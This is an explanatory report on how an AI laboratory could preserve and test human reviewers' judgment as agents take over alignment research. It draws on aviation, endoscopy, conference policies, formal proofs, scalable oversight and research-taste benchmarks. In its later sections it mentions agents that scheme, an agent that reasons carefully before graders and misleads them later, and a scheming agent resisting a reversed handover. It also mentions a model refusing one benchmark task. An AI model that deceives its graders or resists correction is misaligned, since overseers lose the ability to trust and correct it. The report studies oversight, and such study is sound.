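An AI that withholds advice on some questions might also keep experts engaged. In *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance*, Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues (2026) compared an AI that advised on every financial decision in a series with one that advised on only some. People who considered themselves experts accepted more of the advice they received from the selective AI, apparently because weighing advice against their own view every time was tiring. Others tended to accept less. All of the advice was sound, so accepting more of it was an improvement, but the same openness could have done harm if some of the advice had been wrong.

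### Measuring calibrated trust

A laboratory can check whether a reviewer's trust in an agent is calibrated by sorting the agent's claims by type and comparing how often she accepts each type with how often the agent is right about it. Sorting by type helps because an overall average can hide serious errors.

Suppose a reviewer assesses 100 claims by an AI agent about whether code works and 100 about what results mean (the numbers are invented). The agent is right in 90 of the claims about code and 50 of the claims about results. The reviewer accepts 70 of each type, and within each type she is no more likely to accept a right claim than a wrong one.

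| Type of claim | Agent right | Reviewer accepts | Right claims rejected | Wrong claims accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whether code works | 90 | 70 | 27 | 7 |
| What results mean | 50 | 70 | 15 | 35 |
| Total | 140 | 140 | 42 | 42 |

The reviewer trusts the agent too little on code and too much on interpretation, but she appears perfectly calibrated overall because the agent is right 70 per cent of the time and she accepts 70 per cent of its claims.

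Correcting the two rates would not be enough. If she accepted 90 claims about code and 50 about interpretation, still without telling right from wrong within each type, her trust would match the agent's reliability on both. Yet she would accept 9 wrong claims about code and 25 about interpretation, and reject just as many right ones. The laboratory therefore has to count wrongly accepted and wrongly rejected claims separately. Bo and colleagues combine the two in a ratio:

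share of right advice accepted / share of wrong advice accepted.

A ratio of 1 means people follow right and wrong advice equally often. The ratio includes only cases in which the advice differed from the person's first answer, since agreement doesn't show reliance. On logic questions, it was 1.17 for people who saw only the advice and 1.62 for those who also saw a reminder to verify it.

Accepting a wrong claim doesn't prove that the AI misled the reviewer, because she might have made the same mistake alone. Jain and colleagues therefore compare people's errors with and without help on the sentences the AI gets wrong. Their unaided participants misjudged 38.5 per cent of these, so only errors above that rate count as over-reliance.

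Reviewers' own sense of how well they are doing cannot replace these counts. On Bo and colleagues' logic questions, people's confidence rose more when they had wrongly accepted or rejected advice than when they had judged it correctly. But the counts require knowing the right answers. A laboratory can get these by further testing for code and some interpretations, but seldom for an overall safety assessment.

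### A routine for reading an experiment report

Suppose an agent reports that a new training method cut a model's rate of lying in honesty tests from 12 to 3 per cent. The routine below, which nobody has tested as a whole, illustrates how a reviewer might read the report.

1. She reads the question and the method but not the results. She writes down what she expects, how confident she is and what else could produce fewer lies, such as the model recognising the tests. The meal experiment supports making a decision first, but there is no evidence yet that recording reasons and confidence adds anything.
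2. She reads 20 transcripts before the agent's interpretation of them. Jain and colleagues' results support seeing evidence without a verdict, at least for people new to a task. She draws the transcripts at random so that the agent doesn't choose them, a precaution that these experiments did not test.
3. She picks an important step in the method and writes down what the agent assumed there. The support for this comes from Ghosh and colleagues and is weak.
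4. She checks that the code measures what the report describes, and traces each main claim to a result. Kong, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *AI for Auto-Research*, list code that runs but carries out the wrong method, and fluent text that conceals unsupported claims, among the faults of AI-produced research. These faults are real, but how many of them such a check would catch is unknown.
5. She reads the agent's conclusion and compares it with her notes. If they disagree, she looks for the evidence that would settle the matter before changing her mind. Sánchez describes good use of diagnostic AI in much the same way, as a proposal and not a tested method.
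6. She records which claims she accepted, by type, and adds the right answers when they become known. This makes it possible to measure her trust. Whether seeing the record would improve her judgment is untested, although the feedback in the fractions experiment did change how people used their assistant.

All this might take two hours per report, so a reviewer who gets 200 reports a week could do it for at most 20. Choosing those by the agent's confidence would be risky, because GPT-5-mini's confidence was a poor guide to its errors. She could instead choose the reports the safety assessment most depends on and add a few at random, which would give her some chance of finding a serious fault in a report nobody had thought important.

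## Practising and testing judgment without AI

A careful routine for reading agents' reports is of little use to a reviewer who can no longer recognise faults. A laboratory could help its researchers keep that ability by having them do some of their work without AI, and it would have to test them to find out whether this was working. Airlines and their regulators have faced the same problem for years.

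### Hand flying in airlines

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) reminded airlines in 2013 that pilots need practice at flying by hand, and revised its advice in June 2025. *Manual Flight Training and Operations* (2025) encourages airlines to include hand flying in their training and, where feasible, on ordinary flights. It advises each airline to decide when this is suitable, given the weather, the traffic and the crew's experience, and to write the conditions into its manual. The advice is not mandatory, and EASA judged that the problem did not warrant a safety directive. In 2025, some European airlines still required full automation except during take-off and landing, while others encouraged pilots to switch it off whenever possible below a certain altitude.

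The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) recommends more practice. Its non-binding advisory circular *Flightpath Management* (2022) urges airlines to encourage pilots to fly whole departures and arrivals by hand, and potentially entire flights. But US regulations require airlines to train pilots in certain hand-flown manoeuvres. These include recovering from a stall, handling an engine failure on take-off and flying without reliable airspeed readings, the problem that misled 15 of the 16 pilots in the 747 experiment.

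The FAA doubts that such exercises are enough to measure skill. Pilots have repeated many of them so often that they may do well without being able to handle anything else. The FAA suggests adding surprises, such as a visual approach flown by hand from 20 miles out without the steering display, automatic thrust or guidance from air traffic control. It also wants airlines to test how pilots think during abnormal events, because accident and incident reports link hand-flying errors during those events to weak cognitive skills.

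Neither regulator says how much practice is enough. The FAA advises against quotas, such as ten hours of hand flying a month, unless validated scientific evidence supports them. EASA asks airlines to use recorded flight data to track how hand flying affects pilots' precision, but it reports no results.

In 2025 Sunjoo Advani, who heads an aviation consultancy, presented a survey of just over 20 airlines. According to Halldale's *Global Survey Reveals Manual Flight Skills Crisis* (2025), 30 per cent of the respondents, who included training managers and chief pilots, admitted that they had limited knowledge of how well their pilots flew by hand. All the European airlines said that their pilots practised hand flying both in simulators and on ordinary flights. The survey recorded what managers said about training but did not measure anyone's flying, so it cannot show whether the practice helped.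 Respondents also said that less experienced pilots practise least, and that many pilots avoid hand flying because the airline's monitoring system might flag an imprecise flight.

Older research gives some reason to doubt that occasional practice can replace doing the job. *The Doing* (Gawron, 2019) reviews a 1967 comparison of 176 military pilots. Pilots who flew only to stay proficient had more deficiencies than those with regular flying duties, and those who had flown only for proficiency for two years or more had the most. The two groups may have differed in other ways, and the comparison doesn't show how the proficiency-only pilots would have flown without any practice.

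Relearning can be quick, though. In a 1971 study that Gawron describes, commercial pilots whose skills had slipped needed about 25 minutes of ground instruction and an hour and a half in the air to regain proficiency. An autopilot can fail on any flight, but a laboratory usually knows when it will assess its next agent, so it could give reviewers a refresher shortly beforehand. A refresher would help only reviewers who once had the skill, and judgment about research may not come back as fast as flying does.

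### Monitoring doctors who use AI

In December 2025, the European Society of Gastrointestinal Endoscopy issued its first curriculum for using AI, *Curriculum for safe and effective use of artificial intelligence in endoscopy*, by Mori, Kopylov and colleagues. In an anonymous vote, 92 per cent of participants agreed that clinics should monitor measures such as the adenoma detection rate before, during and after they introduce AI. Mori and colleagues add that a clinic might withdraw a system that has unwanted effects, and might need a period without AI to see how the system has affected doctors' own ability.

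These statements are expert opinion, because the society found too few prospective studies to grade the evidence. The society does not intend them as rules. The experts made no recommendation on whether trainees should start with AI or learn the basic skills first.

A research laboratory could measure how well people write safety assessments before agents take over that job. Anthropic can no longer take such a baseline for its researchers' coding, because Claude already writes almost all of their code. A period without AI would also help to show whether researchers have lost a skill or only changed their habits. They could take one test on their first day without agents and a similar one two weeks later. If a low first score recovered by the second test, that would suggest a changed habit, although two weeks of practice might also restore part of a lost skill.

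Sánchez proposes two further measures for hospitals and stresses that both need testing before anyone relies on them. One is how often clinicians override the AI. But a careful reviewer and a careless one can have the same override rate. Suppose an AI makes 1,000 claims, of which 50 are wrong. A careful reviewer who rejects 40 of the wrong claims and 10 correct ones overrides the AI 50 times. If only 10 of the claims were wrong, a careless reviewer who rejected 2 of those and 48 correct ones would also override it 50 times. Sánchez therefore wants clinicians to record their reasons for accepting or rejecting advice, so that others can interpret the rate.

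He also suggests regularly auditing how well clinicians perform without AI. He leaves open how often to do this, how small a change an audit could detect and how to allow for changes in the mix of patients. A laboratory would face the same questions and would also have to choose a measure to replace the adenoma detection rate.

### Research without the agents

The closest equivalent of hand flying would be for researchers to regularly plan, run and debug a small experiment without AI. Typing code from memory is probably the least useful part. The FAA's concern about pilots' cognitive skills suggests that the practice should focus on deciding what to measure and working out why a result looks wrong, using experiments likely to produce surprises.

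If the practice were voluntary, newcomers, who have the most to learn, might do the least of it, as inexperienced pilots do. Researchers might also avoid it if managers compared their output in those weeks with everyone else's, which would give them the same reason as the pilots to leave the automation on. A laboratory would therefore have to exclude this time from performance reviews.

Researchers could spend some of their time replicating a random sample of the agents' results. They would start from the question and choose their own method, since rerunning an agent's code would repeat its mistakes. Replicating a sample is a poor way to catch individual errors. If 2 of 200 results are wrong and researchers replicate 10, there is only about a 10 per cent chance that their sample includes either error.

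Replication is more useful for practice and for estimating how often the agents are wrong. A group that replicated 10 results a month and found no errors in a year could be 95 per cent confident that the error rate for that kind of result was below about 2.5 per cent. This assumes the replications would have exposed any errors, which is doubtful if the researchers and the agents share a mistaken theory.

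### Planted errors and finished projects

A laboratory also needs to know how often reviewers notice mistakes, and it could find out by planting some. Someone outside the review would copy an agent's report, introduce a known fault, such as by removing a control experiment, and mix the copy with unaltered reports. The laboratory would measure both the share of planted errors a reviewer finds and the share of sound reports she wrongly rejects, since she could catch every error by rejecting everything. The same person would reveal the faults afterwards to give her feedback and keep altered reports out of real decisions.

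Testing a reviewer without AI, when she knows that some reports contain errors, measures what she can find. Planting errors in her ordinary work, where she has agents to help her, measures what she usually finds. If she does well on the first test and badly on the second, she still has the skill but isn't using it, so more practice might not help her. *Embedding artificial intelligence literacy in endoscopy training* (Lei, Marlicz and colleagues, 2026) suggests a related exercise for doctors, in which simulations make the AI and the doctor disagree to expose too much or too little trust in the AI.

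A short test gives only a rough score. If a reviewer finds 16 of 20 planted errors, her catch rate is 80 per cent, but the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 56 to 94 per cent. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a fall from 80 to 60 per cent, a laboratory would need about 80 planted errors in each round. To reach that number, it would probably have to combine a whole team's results, and might then overlook one person's decline.

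Planted errors test how closely people read a report. For broader judgment, a laboratory could use finished projects whose outcome the researcher doesn't know. She might read the plan and early results of a project on a new training method, then estimate the probability that the method also worked on a larger model. A common way to score such an estimate is the Brier score,

(p − o)²,

where p is her probability and o is 1 if the method worked and 0 if it didn't. An estimate of 80 per cent scores 0.04 if the method worked and 0.64 if it failed. Lower scores are better, and someone who always answers 50 per cent averages 0.25.

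The researcher must not already know how the project ended. In a small field, this may mean using another team's unpublished work. If an AI agent helps her, its training data must not include the outcome either.

### Experiments that could score judgment

Bowkis and colleagues recommend finished projects as a source of hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks whose answers are now known. They also suggest using tasks that an expert can judge easily but a non-expert cannot. Most of the experiments they propose would score agents or review methods, but several could be adapted with small changes to score a person's judgment.

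| Proposed experiment | What it would measure | How to get a score for a person |
|---|---|---|
| Continue a finished project from its notes and code | Agents, compared with people | Compare her predictions of later results with what the team found |
| Forecast sets of related events | Agents' ability to combine linked evidence | Give her the same sets and calculate her Brier score |
| Have non-experts and agents solve finished research problems together | Ways of organising and reviewing the work | Count her correct answers on similar problems, with and without agents |
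| Help non-experts judge work that experts can judge | Methods of supporting human reviewers | Count how often she agrees with the experts when she has no help |
| Hide errors in a collection of papers | Ways of reviewing research | Count the errors she finds and her false alarms |
| Condense a large body of research into a few new papers | How well another agent can predict the original conclusions from those papers | Have her make the predictions |

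Two further proposals concern how an agent's training carries over to new tasks, and would not yield a score for a person.

Forecasting related events comes closest to testing for the mistake of treating ten papers with a shared assumption as independent. Suppose a finished model went through three safety tests, each with a 20 per cent chance of failure. If the tests were independent, all three would fail 0.8 per cent of the time (0.2³). If they always passed or failed together, all three would fail 20 per cent of the time. Over many such linked sets, a reviewer who always put the chance of a triple failure at 0.8 per cent would have an average Brier score of about 0.197, while one who recognised the link and answered 20 per cent would average 0.160. The gap is small, so the laboratory would need many sets to tell the two reviewers apart.

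Continuing a finished project is harder to score fairly, because a researcher might choose a different next step from the original team's, and hers might have been better. So it seems safer to score how well she predicts what the team's experiments found than how often she agrees with the team's decisions.

A laboratory could also use the collection of papers with hidden errors to tell whether its reviewers are getting worse or the errors in their usual work are getting harder to find. To keep the test equally difficult, the laboratory would have to give the same papers each year to similar reviewers who had not seen them.

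### Asking authors to explain their work

Computer scientists have begun to check whether authors understand their own papers. The programme committee of the Symposium on Theory of Computing (STOC), a leading conference in the field, warns in *Explaining the New Policies* that AI has made it much easier to write papers on important open problems without understanding them. For the 2027 conference, each author may submit at most five papers, and the organisers post every submission publicly with its authors' names. The organisers allow authors and reviewers to use AI, but expect reviewers to evaluate the work themselves.

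Each STOC paper also needs a 20- to 30-minute video in which at least one author explains the main results and the ideas behind the proofs. The *Author Video Instructions* allow AI to help prepare the talk, but a human author has to give it and appear on screen. Reviewers don't have to watch the video, but they may reject a paper solely because the talk is poor.

The committee describes the policies as experiments. According to STOC's *Call for Papers*, authors will not learn the decisions until February 2027, so it is too early to know whether the videos help reviewers spot authors who don't understand their work. Despite the limit of five papers, STOC lists 1,665 submissions, about twice as many as in each of the previous two years. The committee had expected 1,200 to 1,600, and perhaps many more without the new policies, so the limit may have kept some papers out.

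ICLR, a machine-learning conference, chose limits that reduce the number of papers but don't test anyone's understanding. For 2027, it allows each author up to 20 papers, or one if they have never published at a major conference in AI or a related field.

Universities could also test understanding when they hire. If a hiring committee read only a few of each candidate's recent papers and questioned the candidate closely about them, candidates would gain little from producing dozens of papers with AI, and might do better to study a few thoroughly.

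An AI laboratory could similarly ask a reviewer to explain a safety assessment to colleagues before she signs it. This would take little time. Watching one 20-to-30-minute video for every STOC submission would take 555 to 833 hours, or about six to eight hours for each of the committee's 99 members. A live session would be a stricter test than a video, because a reviewer can rehearse a script that an agent wrote but cannot prepare for every question. The session might also reveal that she understands less than she thought. But someone can explain a flawed argument clearly without noticing the flaw, so the laboratory would still need to test reviewers with planted errors.

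### What practice and testing would cost

A researcher who works without agents one day in ten loses at most a tenth of her output, however productive the agents make her. If they make her eight times as productive, she loses about 9 per cent (0.1 × (1 − 1/8)). That may still be too much for a laboratory that fears a competitor will release a more powerful system first. Managers would notice the lost work immediately, but the benefit might not appear until a reviewer caught a serious error years later.

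US regulations require airlines to train pilots in certain hand-flown manoeuvres, and each airline has less reason to skip this training because its competitors have to provide it too. A rule for all the leading AI laboratories could likewise give each of them less reason to skip practice without AI. But the rule would have to specify how much practice is enough, which aviation regulators have not managed to do, and the airlines in Advani's survey disagreed about making any practice mandatory. It would be easier to require laboratories to test their reviewers and publish the results, and to let each decide how to keep its scores up, though laboratories might then coach reviewers for the test.

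Tests can also become outdated as the work changes. A set of experiment reports from 2026 might be a poor test of someone who spends 2028 judging metrics that agents have invented. If the laboratory replaced the whole set, it could no longer compare new scores with old ones. It could keep some old reports in each round and add new ones, but reviewers who saw the old ones too often would learn them. The test would then measure how well people had prepared for it, as the pilots' familiar exercises did.

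Planted errors are probably easier to find than real ones, because someone had to think of them first. A laboratory that uses them to estimate how many real errors it has missed will therefore probably underestimate the number. Suppose reviewers catch 8 of 10 planted errors and also find 4 real ones. If both kinds are equally hard to find, the reports contained about 5 real errors, and reviewers missed 1. If reviewers are only half as likely to find a real error, the reports contained about 10 real errors, and reviewers missed 6. Planting an error in every tenth report may also make reviewers more alert than they would be if errors were rare, which improves their reviewing but makes the score less realistic.

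A laboratory could make the test harder by planting errors that earlier reviewers missed and others later found. It could also have an agent plant the errors, as Bowkis and colleagues propose. The agent might produce errors that people would not think of, but somebody would have to confirm that each one was wrong before using it to score reviewers.

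## Whether alignment plans could rely less on human judgment

Researchers' loss of judgment would matter less if proof-checking software, experiments and other AI systems could do the checking in their place. Each can do part of it, but the remaining work may be what people already do badly or are most likely to forget how to do.

### What a machine-checked proof settles

In October 2026 OpenAI announced that its AI had refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a conjecture from 1999 on which computer scientists had based many other results. It concerns 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether n true-or-false variables can be set so as to satisfy a list of conditions, each involving three of them. A computer can always try all 2ⁿ combinations. According to the hypothesis, every method needs time of at least 2^(cn), for some fixed c greater than zero. OpenAI's algorithm takes time of roughly

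2^(O(n log log n / √log n)).

Since log log n / √log n shrinks towards zero as n grows, the exponent eventually falls below cn for any c.

OpenAI also published a proof in Lean, a formal language whose software accepts a proof only if every step follows by fixed rules. Two days after the announcement, the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow wrote in Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) that he had not verified the proof himself, but that it was safe to assume the hypothesis was false. A reader with no intuition for the subject could rely on the theorem just as safely. Lean can have faults, as *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576* describes, but it is no more likely to accept an invalid step when a reviewer is tired or complacent. Software can therefore replace the judgment that people might lose in checking whether a formal proof is correct.

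People still have to decide whether the theorem is the one they wanted. In *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, Szeider, of TU Wien, checked the statement that Lean had verified and found that it correctly expressed the intended result, though with a slightly weaker bound than the written paper's. He also worked out that the algorithm tries every combination on any input with fewer than 2^131071 variables and clauses, which the paper did not mention. It therefore saves no time on any problem that would fit in a computer's memory. The theorem is true and important, but a reader could wrongly take it to mean that computers can now solve large 3-SAT problems quickly, and Lean's verification would not prevent that mistake.

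A small change in a formal statement can make it false or trivial. *The Faithfulness Gap* (2026) gives the example of the textbook theorem that every continuous function on a compact set attains its maximum. One plausible Lean version is false because it leaves out the condition that the set contains at least one point. Another reverses the order of two phrases, so it claims only that for each point there is some point at which the function is at least as high. This is trivially true because both can be the same point. Current systems for translating mathematics into Lean accept both versions alongside the faithful one. Lean would rightly accept a proof of the trivial version, and a reader who saw only that the "maximum theorem" had passed would learn nothing from it.

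The written argument can also differ from the one the software checked. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, gave a chatbot a wrong proof that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. The proof factorised the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)² instead of (x − 1)²(x + 1). When they asked the chatbot to put this argument into Lean, it returned a valid proof that used the correct factors. Lean had verified a true theorem, but the written proof was still wrong. They found milder mismatches in OpenAI's proof that solutions to the Navier–Stokes equations for fluid flow can break down in finite time. For instance, one written estimate is stronger than the nearest one in the Lean code. They claim only that the Lean code is no evidence that the written proof is right, not that the written proof is wrong.

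Somebody therefore has to compare the Lean proof with the printed one. For Anthropic's published refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, "AI models, not a mechanical check" made the comparison, according to a company statement quoted in Novaknown's *Anthropic's AI-written ETH Proof Was Checked by Copies of the Same AI* (2026).

These gaps are much wider in AI safety. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (2026) reports that the engineers who verified seL4, the core of an operating system, needed many rounds of revision to make the formal specification match what they wanted the software to do. They at least knew what an operating system should do, but nobody can yet write "this agent is not scheming" as a formal statement about the billions of numbers that make up a model. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) concluded that formal verification could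 not yet give strong assurances about how the most advanced systems behave. Verification is more promising for the software around a model. For example, a laboratory might prove that an agent's container blocks every connection to the internet, so that its reviewers would not have to judge this themselves.

The refutation also removed the support for many other results at once. Computer scientists had shown that many problems are hard if the Exponential Time Hypothesis is true. Fortnow points out that those problems may still be hard, but these results no longer give a reason to think so. The affected results were easy to identify because each one stated the hypothesis as a condition. Ten safety papers that rest on one theory of how agents behave may not mention it, which could make them harder to identify if the theory turned out to be wrong.

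### What experiments can settle

Most alignment research is not mathematics, but much of it can be tested. Carlsmith sorts research by how people can evaluate it. For what he calls "number-go-up" research, they check whether a metric improved. For "normal science", in which he includes mathematics, they check whether a hypothesis fits the data, what new predictions it makes and whether the calculations are right. Experiments and formal methods help little with conceptual research, such as philosophy or forecasting the distant future, so people have to rely on thinking about it. They have a much weaker record of reaching agreement this way than in the other two kinds of research.

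He is optimistic because of the order in which a laboratory could automate these. He thinks a lot of alignment research is normal science, which people have a good record of evaluating. Agents could do a huge amount of it first, including experiments on how to detect scheming, how a model's behaviour carries over to new situations and how AI can help people evaluate research. The laboratory could then use what it learned to automate the conceptual work more safely. For example, agents might test a review method on thousands of questions with known answers before anyone used it on a question without one.

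The early steps already work. Chen and colleagues had agents look for training methods to reduce ten alignment failures measurable with public benchmarks, including deception and susceptibility to jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safeguards). The agents' best methods reduced the failures significantly and largely preserved the models' general abilities. A reviewer can judge results like these by their scores, so her intuition about which method should work matters little.

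A commenter on Carlsmith's essay objected that real-world results eventually correct mistakes in capabilities research, while alignment research ultimately depends on human evaluation, which may be faulty. Developers who misjudge whether a system has become more capable will eventually find out from its revenue, or later from how many chips and how much electricity the economy produces. They can also try again after a failure, whereas an alignment failure could be permanent. Capabilities research might therefore be easier to automate, however hard people work on automating alignment. Carlsmith replied that this was very possible.

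The objection implies that agents could speed up both kinds of research and still leave alignment further behind, though it doesn't show that alignment research is impossible to automate. Carlsmith points out, somewhat reassuringly, that developers who want to sell AI for biology or engineering also have to learn how to evaluate work that is hard to check. But he adds that they may learn this too late, after AI has begun to improve itself quickly.

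Even ordinary experiments need conceptual thinking. Another commenter had looked up how long the brain takes to reabsorb certain signalling chemicals and found figures of about 1 and about 10 milliseconds. Repeating both experiments would only have confirmed both numbers. He believed that one experiment wasn't measuring reabsorption, because the chemicals can clear from the gap between two nerve cells before the cells take them back up. Carlsmith answered that once an AI had suggested this explanation, people could probably test it. The commenter replied that people can check a flaw an AI points out but have no similar way to check an AI's report that nothing is missing.

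A safety reviewer would often be in that position. She could run experiments to check whether a fault found by an agent was real. But to approve an assessment in which the agent had found no faults, she would still need some idea of what a fault it had missed would look like.

### AI systems that help people judge

Scalable oversight methods use AI to help people supervise work they could not evaluate alone. In debate, two AI systems argue about an answer, narrowing their disagreement until a person has to settle only one crucial step. In task decomposition, people or AI systems divide a hard question into easier ones, people check those, and a fixed procedure combines the results. If these methods worked well enough, reviewers would need only the skill to answer small questions, and losing their broader judgment might do little harm.

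Bowkis and colleagues doubt that the small questions would all be easy. Assessing Agent N+1 might involve judging how much an experiment on a model organism (a model trained to misbehave) reveals about whether the agent is scheming. Experts could disagree about that, and a wrong answer could invalidate the whole assessment. Decomposition would still help if each small question were easier to judge than the original one, but nobody knows how often that is true in alignment research.

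It is also unclear how skilled the judge has to be. Carlsmith finds it hard to imagine these methods letting ordinary online workers evaluate new string theory research. Alignment researchers whose judgment had faded would still know far more about their field than those workers know about physics, so his example doesn't show that the methods would fail for these researchers. It does suggest a limit to how much missing expertise good tools can make up for.

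Combining the answers causes a separate problem. Suppose an assessment depends on ten claims, and a reviewer correctly judges that each has a 95 per cent chance of being true. If the claims are independent, the chance that all ten are true is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60 per cent. If they are all true or all false together, it is 95 per cent. If no two can be false at once, it is 50 per cent. Even ten correct judgments therefore don't give the laboratory the overall probability it needs. Debate was designed for deductive arguments, in which true premises guarantee the conclusion, and Bowkis and colleagues argue that no existing method satisfactorily handles linked probabilities.

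### Training agents to seek the truth

A laboratory could also try to train agents whose judgment it can trust on questions that people cannot check. Critics, including Eliezer Yudkowsky and John Wentworth, think that agents trained by people who don't know how to do the research will persuasively repeat those people's mistakes. Clymer (2025) calls this worry "garbage in, garbage out" and argues in *Training AI to do alignment research we don't already know how to do* that developers can avoid the problem.

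Clymer proposes grading how agents reach their conclusions, such as whether they update sensibly on evidence and identify the important uncertainties. Graders would work on questions they have no strong opinions about, such as how a student loan policy will affect university enrolment, and avoid questions like whether guns should be legal. Clymer compares the graders to sweepers in curling, who keep a stone gliding in the right direction but don't place it on the target. Developers could test the agents by withholding all data from after 2020 and checking whether they forecast later events better than people, or rediscover important findings. Developers would then consult several agents trained in slightly different ways. If the agents reached better conclusions than people otherwise would, Clymer thinks the developer should defer to them.

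This partly answers the worry, because a teacher can recognise careful reasoning in a student who ends up knowing more than she does, so the graders' false beliefs need not limit the agents. Forecasts with known outcomes would also test the agents without relying on anyone's opinion of their reasoning.

Clymer accepts that the proposal fails if the agents are seriously misaligned, because an agent that wanted approval or power could reason carefully in front of its graders and mislead them later. Developers would have to rule this out first, which is much of what a safety assessment is for. A commenter objected that the danger was subtly flawed work that was hard to distinguish from good work. Clymer replied that agents trained to find such flaws would find them, insofar as people could identify the agents' subtle mistakes. The graders' skill therefore still matters during training, even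 if nobody needs it afterwards. Graders who already relied on AI might reward reasoning that only looked careful.

### Can AI acquire research taste?

Researchers often use "taste" to mean the judgment they expect to keep longest. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) defines it as the ability to pick interesting problems, design experiments and interpret the results, and tests the last two. Its eight AI research tasks cover subjects such as selecting training data and making models resist hostile prompts. The model under test proposed experiments, and a separate coding agent ran them and reported back. Each attempt could use up to 40 hours of computing on a single H100 chip. Twenty-four human experts, at least two per task, worked under the same limits with the same coding agent, but without AI help in designing experiments or interpreting the results.

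Claude Opus 5.5 was on average 2.3 times as efficient as the best expert attempt at each task (95 per cent interval 1.15 to 4.37). If the expert needed 40 hours of computing to reach a score, a model with that advantage would need about 17. Opus 5.5 did not beat the experts on every task. It refused one of the eight, and models' results often differed enormously from task to task. But its attempts cost an average of $282, compared with $9,123 for the experts'. The efficiency of the best models had also doubled about every three months since December 2025.

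For this kind of work, a laboratory can no longer justify having people choose the experiments by saying that they choose better, so its reason for keeping them in that role has to be what they learn from it.

The result is much weaker evidence about judgments that nobody can score. Jaffe and Sherburn chose tasks that were easy to verify, and scoring typically took under ten minutes. On four tasks, they also tried hiding the metric from two earlier models. Opus 5.0's efficiency relative to the experts fell from 1.12 to 0.54, although the drop was not statistically significant with so few tasks. The comparison also disadvantaged the model, because the experts had been able to see the metric. Even in this version, the researchers knew the correct score, whereas an overall safety assessment has no such score.

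The experts were still better at judging whether an improvement was real or due to chance. In the transcripts that Jaffe and Sherburn reviewed, the strongest experts began by measuring how much the score varied between identical runs, and later ignored any single improvement smaller than that. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment with a different random seed. This observation is informal, and a developer could probably train a model to do this. For now, an agent can do very well on TasteVal despite this weakness, because later scores reveal many of its mistakes. In research without a reliable score, it might build on a chance result and never find out.

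So TasteVal narrows the kinds of human taste worth preserving. A researcher's knack for finding better training recipes is becoming less valuable, but the habit of asking whether an improvement is real, or whether the metric measures the right thing, keeps its value. People still did better than Claude Fable 5 in the *TASTE* comparisons of research proposals, which had no measured outcome. But researchers may have acquired the habit of asking such questions by spending years on the kind of experiments that agents now run better.

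### Keep judging, hand over or hold back

Some people think laboratories should keep humans judging the research throughout. Bisht and colleagues argue that current AI works well as a "co-scientist" but is not built to make discoveries alone, so people should keep at least part of the job, such as specifying the problem or interpreting the results. Models learn from published papers, which leave out most failed attempts and much of what scientists know from practice, such as when a result looks too clean. In 1982 Dan Shechtman observed a pattern in a crystal that the accepted theory ruled out. Other scientists were hostile to the finding for several years, but it later won him a Nobel Prize. Bisht and colleagues think a statistical model would probably have discarded the finding because it contradicted what the model had learned.

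Many human experts rejected Shechtman's result too. Bisht and colleagues also restrict their argument to natural science, exempt mathematics because software can check proofs, and accept that better AI scientists may be possible. Their reasons therefore support keeping people involved while the present weaknesses last. A permanent rule would need another justification, perhaps that people are entitled to decide for themselves whether to build systems more powerful than they are. It would also be hard to follow, because reviewers' approval would become a formality if they could no longer understand the research.

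Clymer's proposal suggests instead that people need to preserve their judgment only until they have good reason to hand over to AI agents. After that, losing it would matter little. But people should not necessarily hand over as soon as agents outperform them. Carlsmith points out that human supervision could still make research safer when agents are well above human level. For example, a reviewer who is worse than an agent at every task might still catch a third of its mistakes.

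This view gives a laboratory a definite reason to fund practice and testing, and a point at which it could stop. But people would need their judgment most when deciding whether the evidence justified a handover, and nobody knows when that will be. A laboratory that expected to hand over within two years might let its researchers' skills lapse, then find after five years that it still needed them. It might also be unable to reverse a mistaken handover, because its researchers would be out of practice and a scheming agent might resist.

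Others could take the fragility of human judgment as a reason not to follow the plan. If the main safeguard weakens as the plan proceeds, and the laboratory can't tell by how much, each new approval deserves less confidence than the one before. The commenter who compared alignment with capabilities favoured laws and norms to slow capabilities research. Carlsmith discusses several alternatives to automating alignment, including a long global pause and research by enhanced humans, for instance through whole brain emulation (running a copy of a human brain on a computer). He thinks counting on any of them would be unwise, but considers restraint in building more capable AI extremely important even if automation succeeds.

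The fragility of human judgment is not enough reason to reject the plan, because the alternatives depend on human judgment too. People working without AI also make mistakes about alignment, and better agents checked by weaker reviewers could still let fewer errors through than they do. The argument is strongest against a laboratory that has never tested its reviewers, and it would be much weaker if regular tests showed that they still caught serious mistakes. A pause would not protect researchers' judgment by itself either. Unless laboratories also changed how they worked, researchers would keep using the agents they already had, and after ten years much of the field might never have worked without them.
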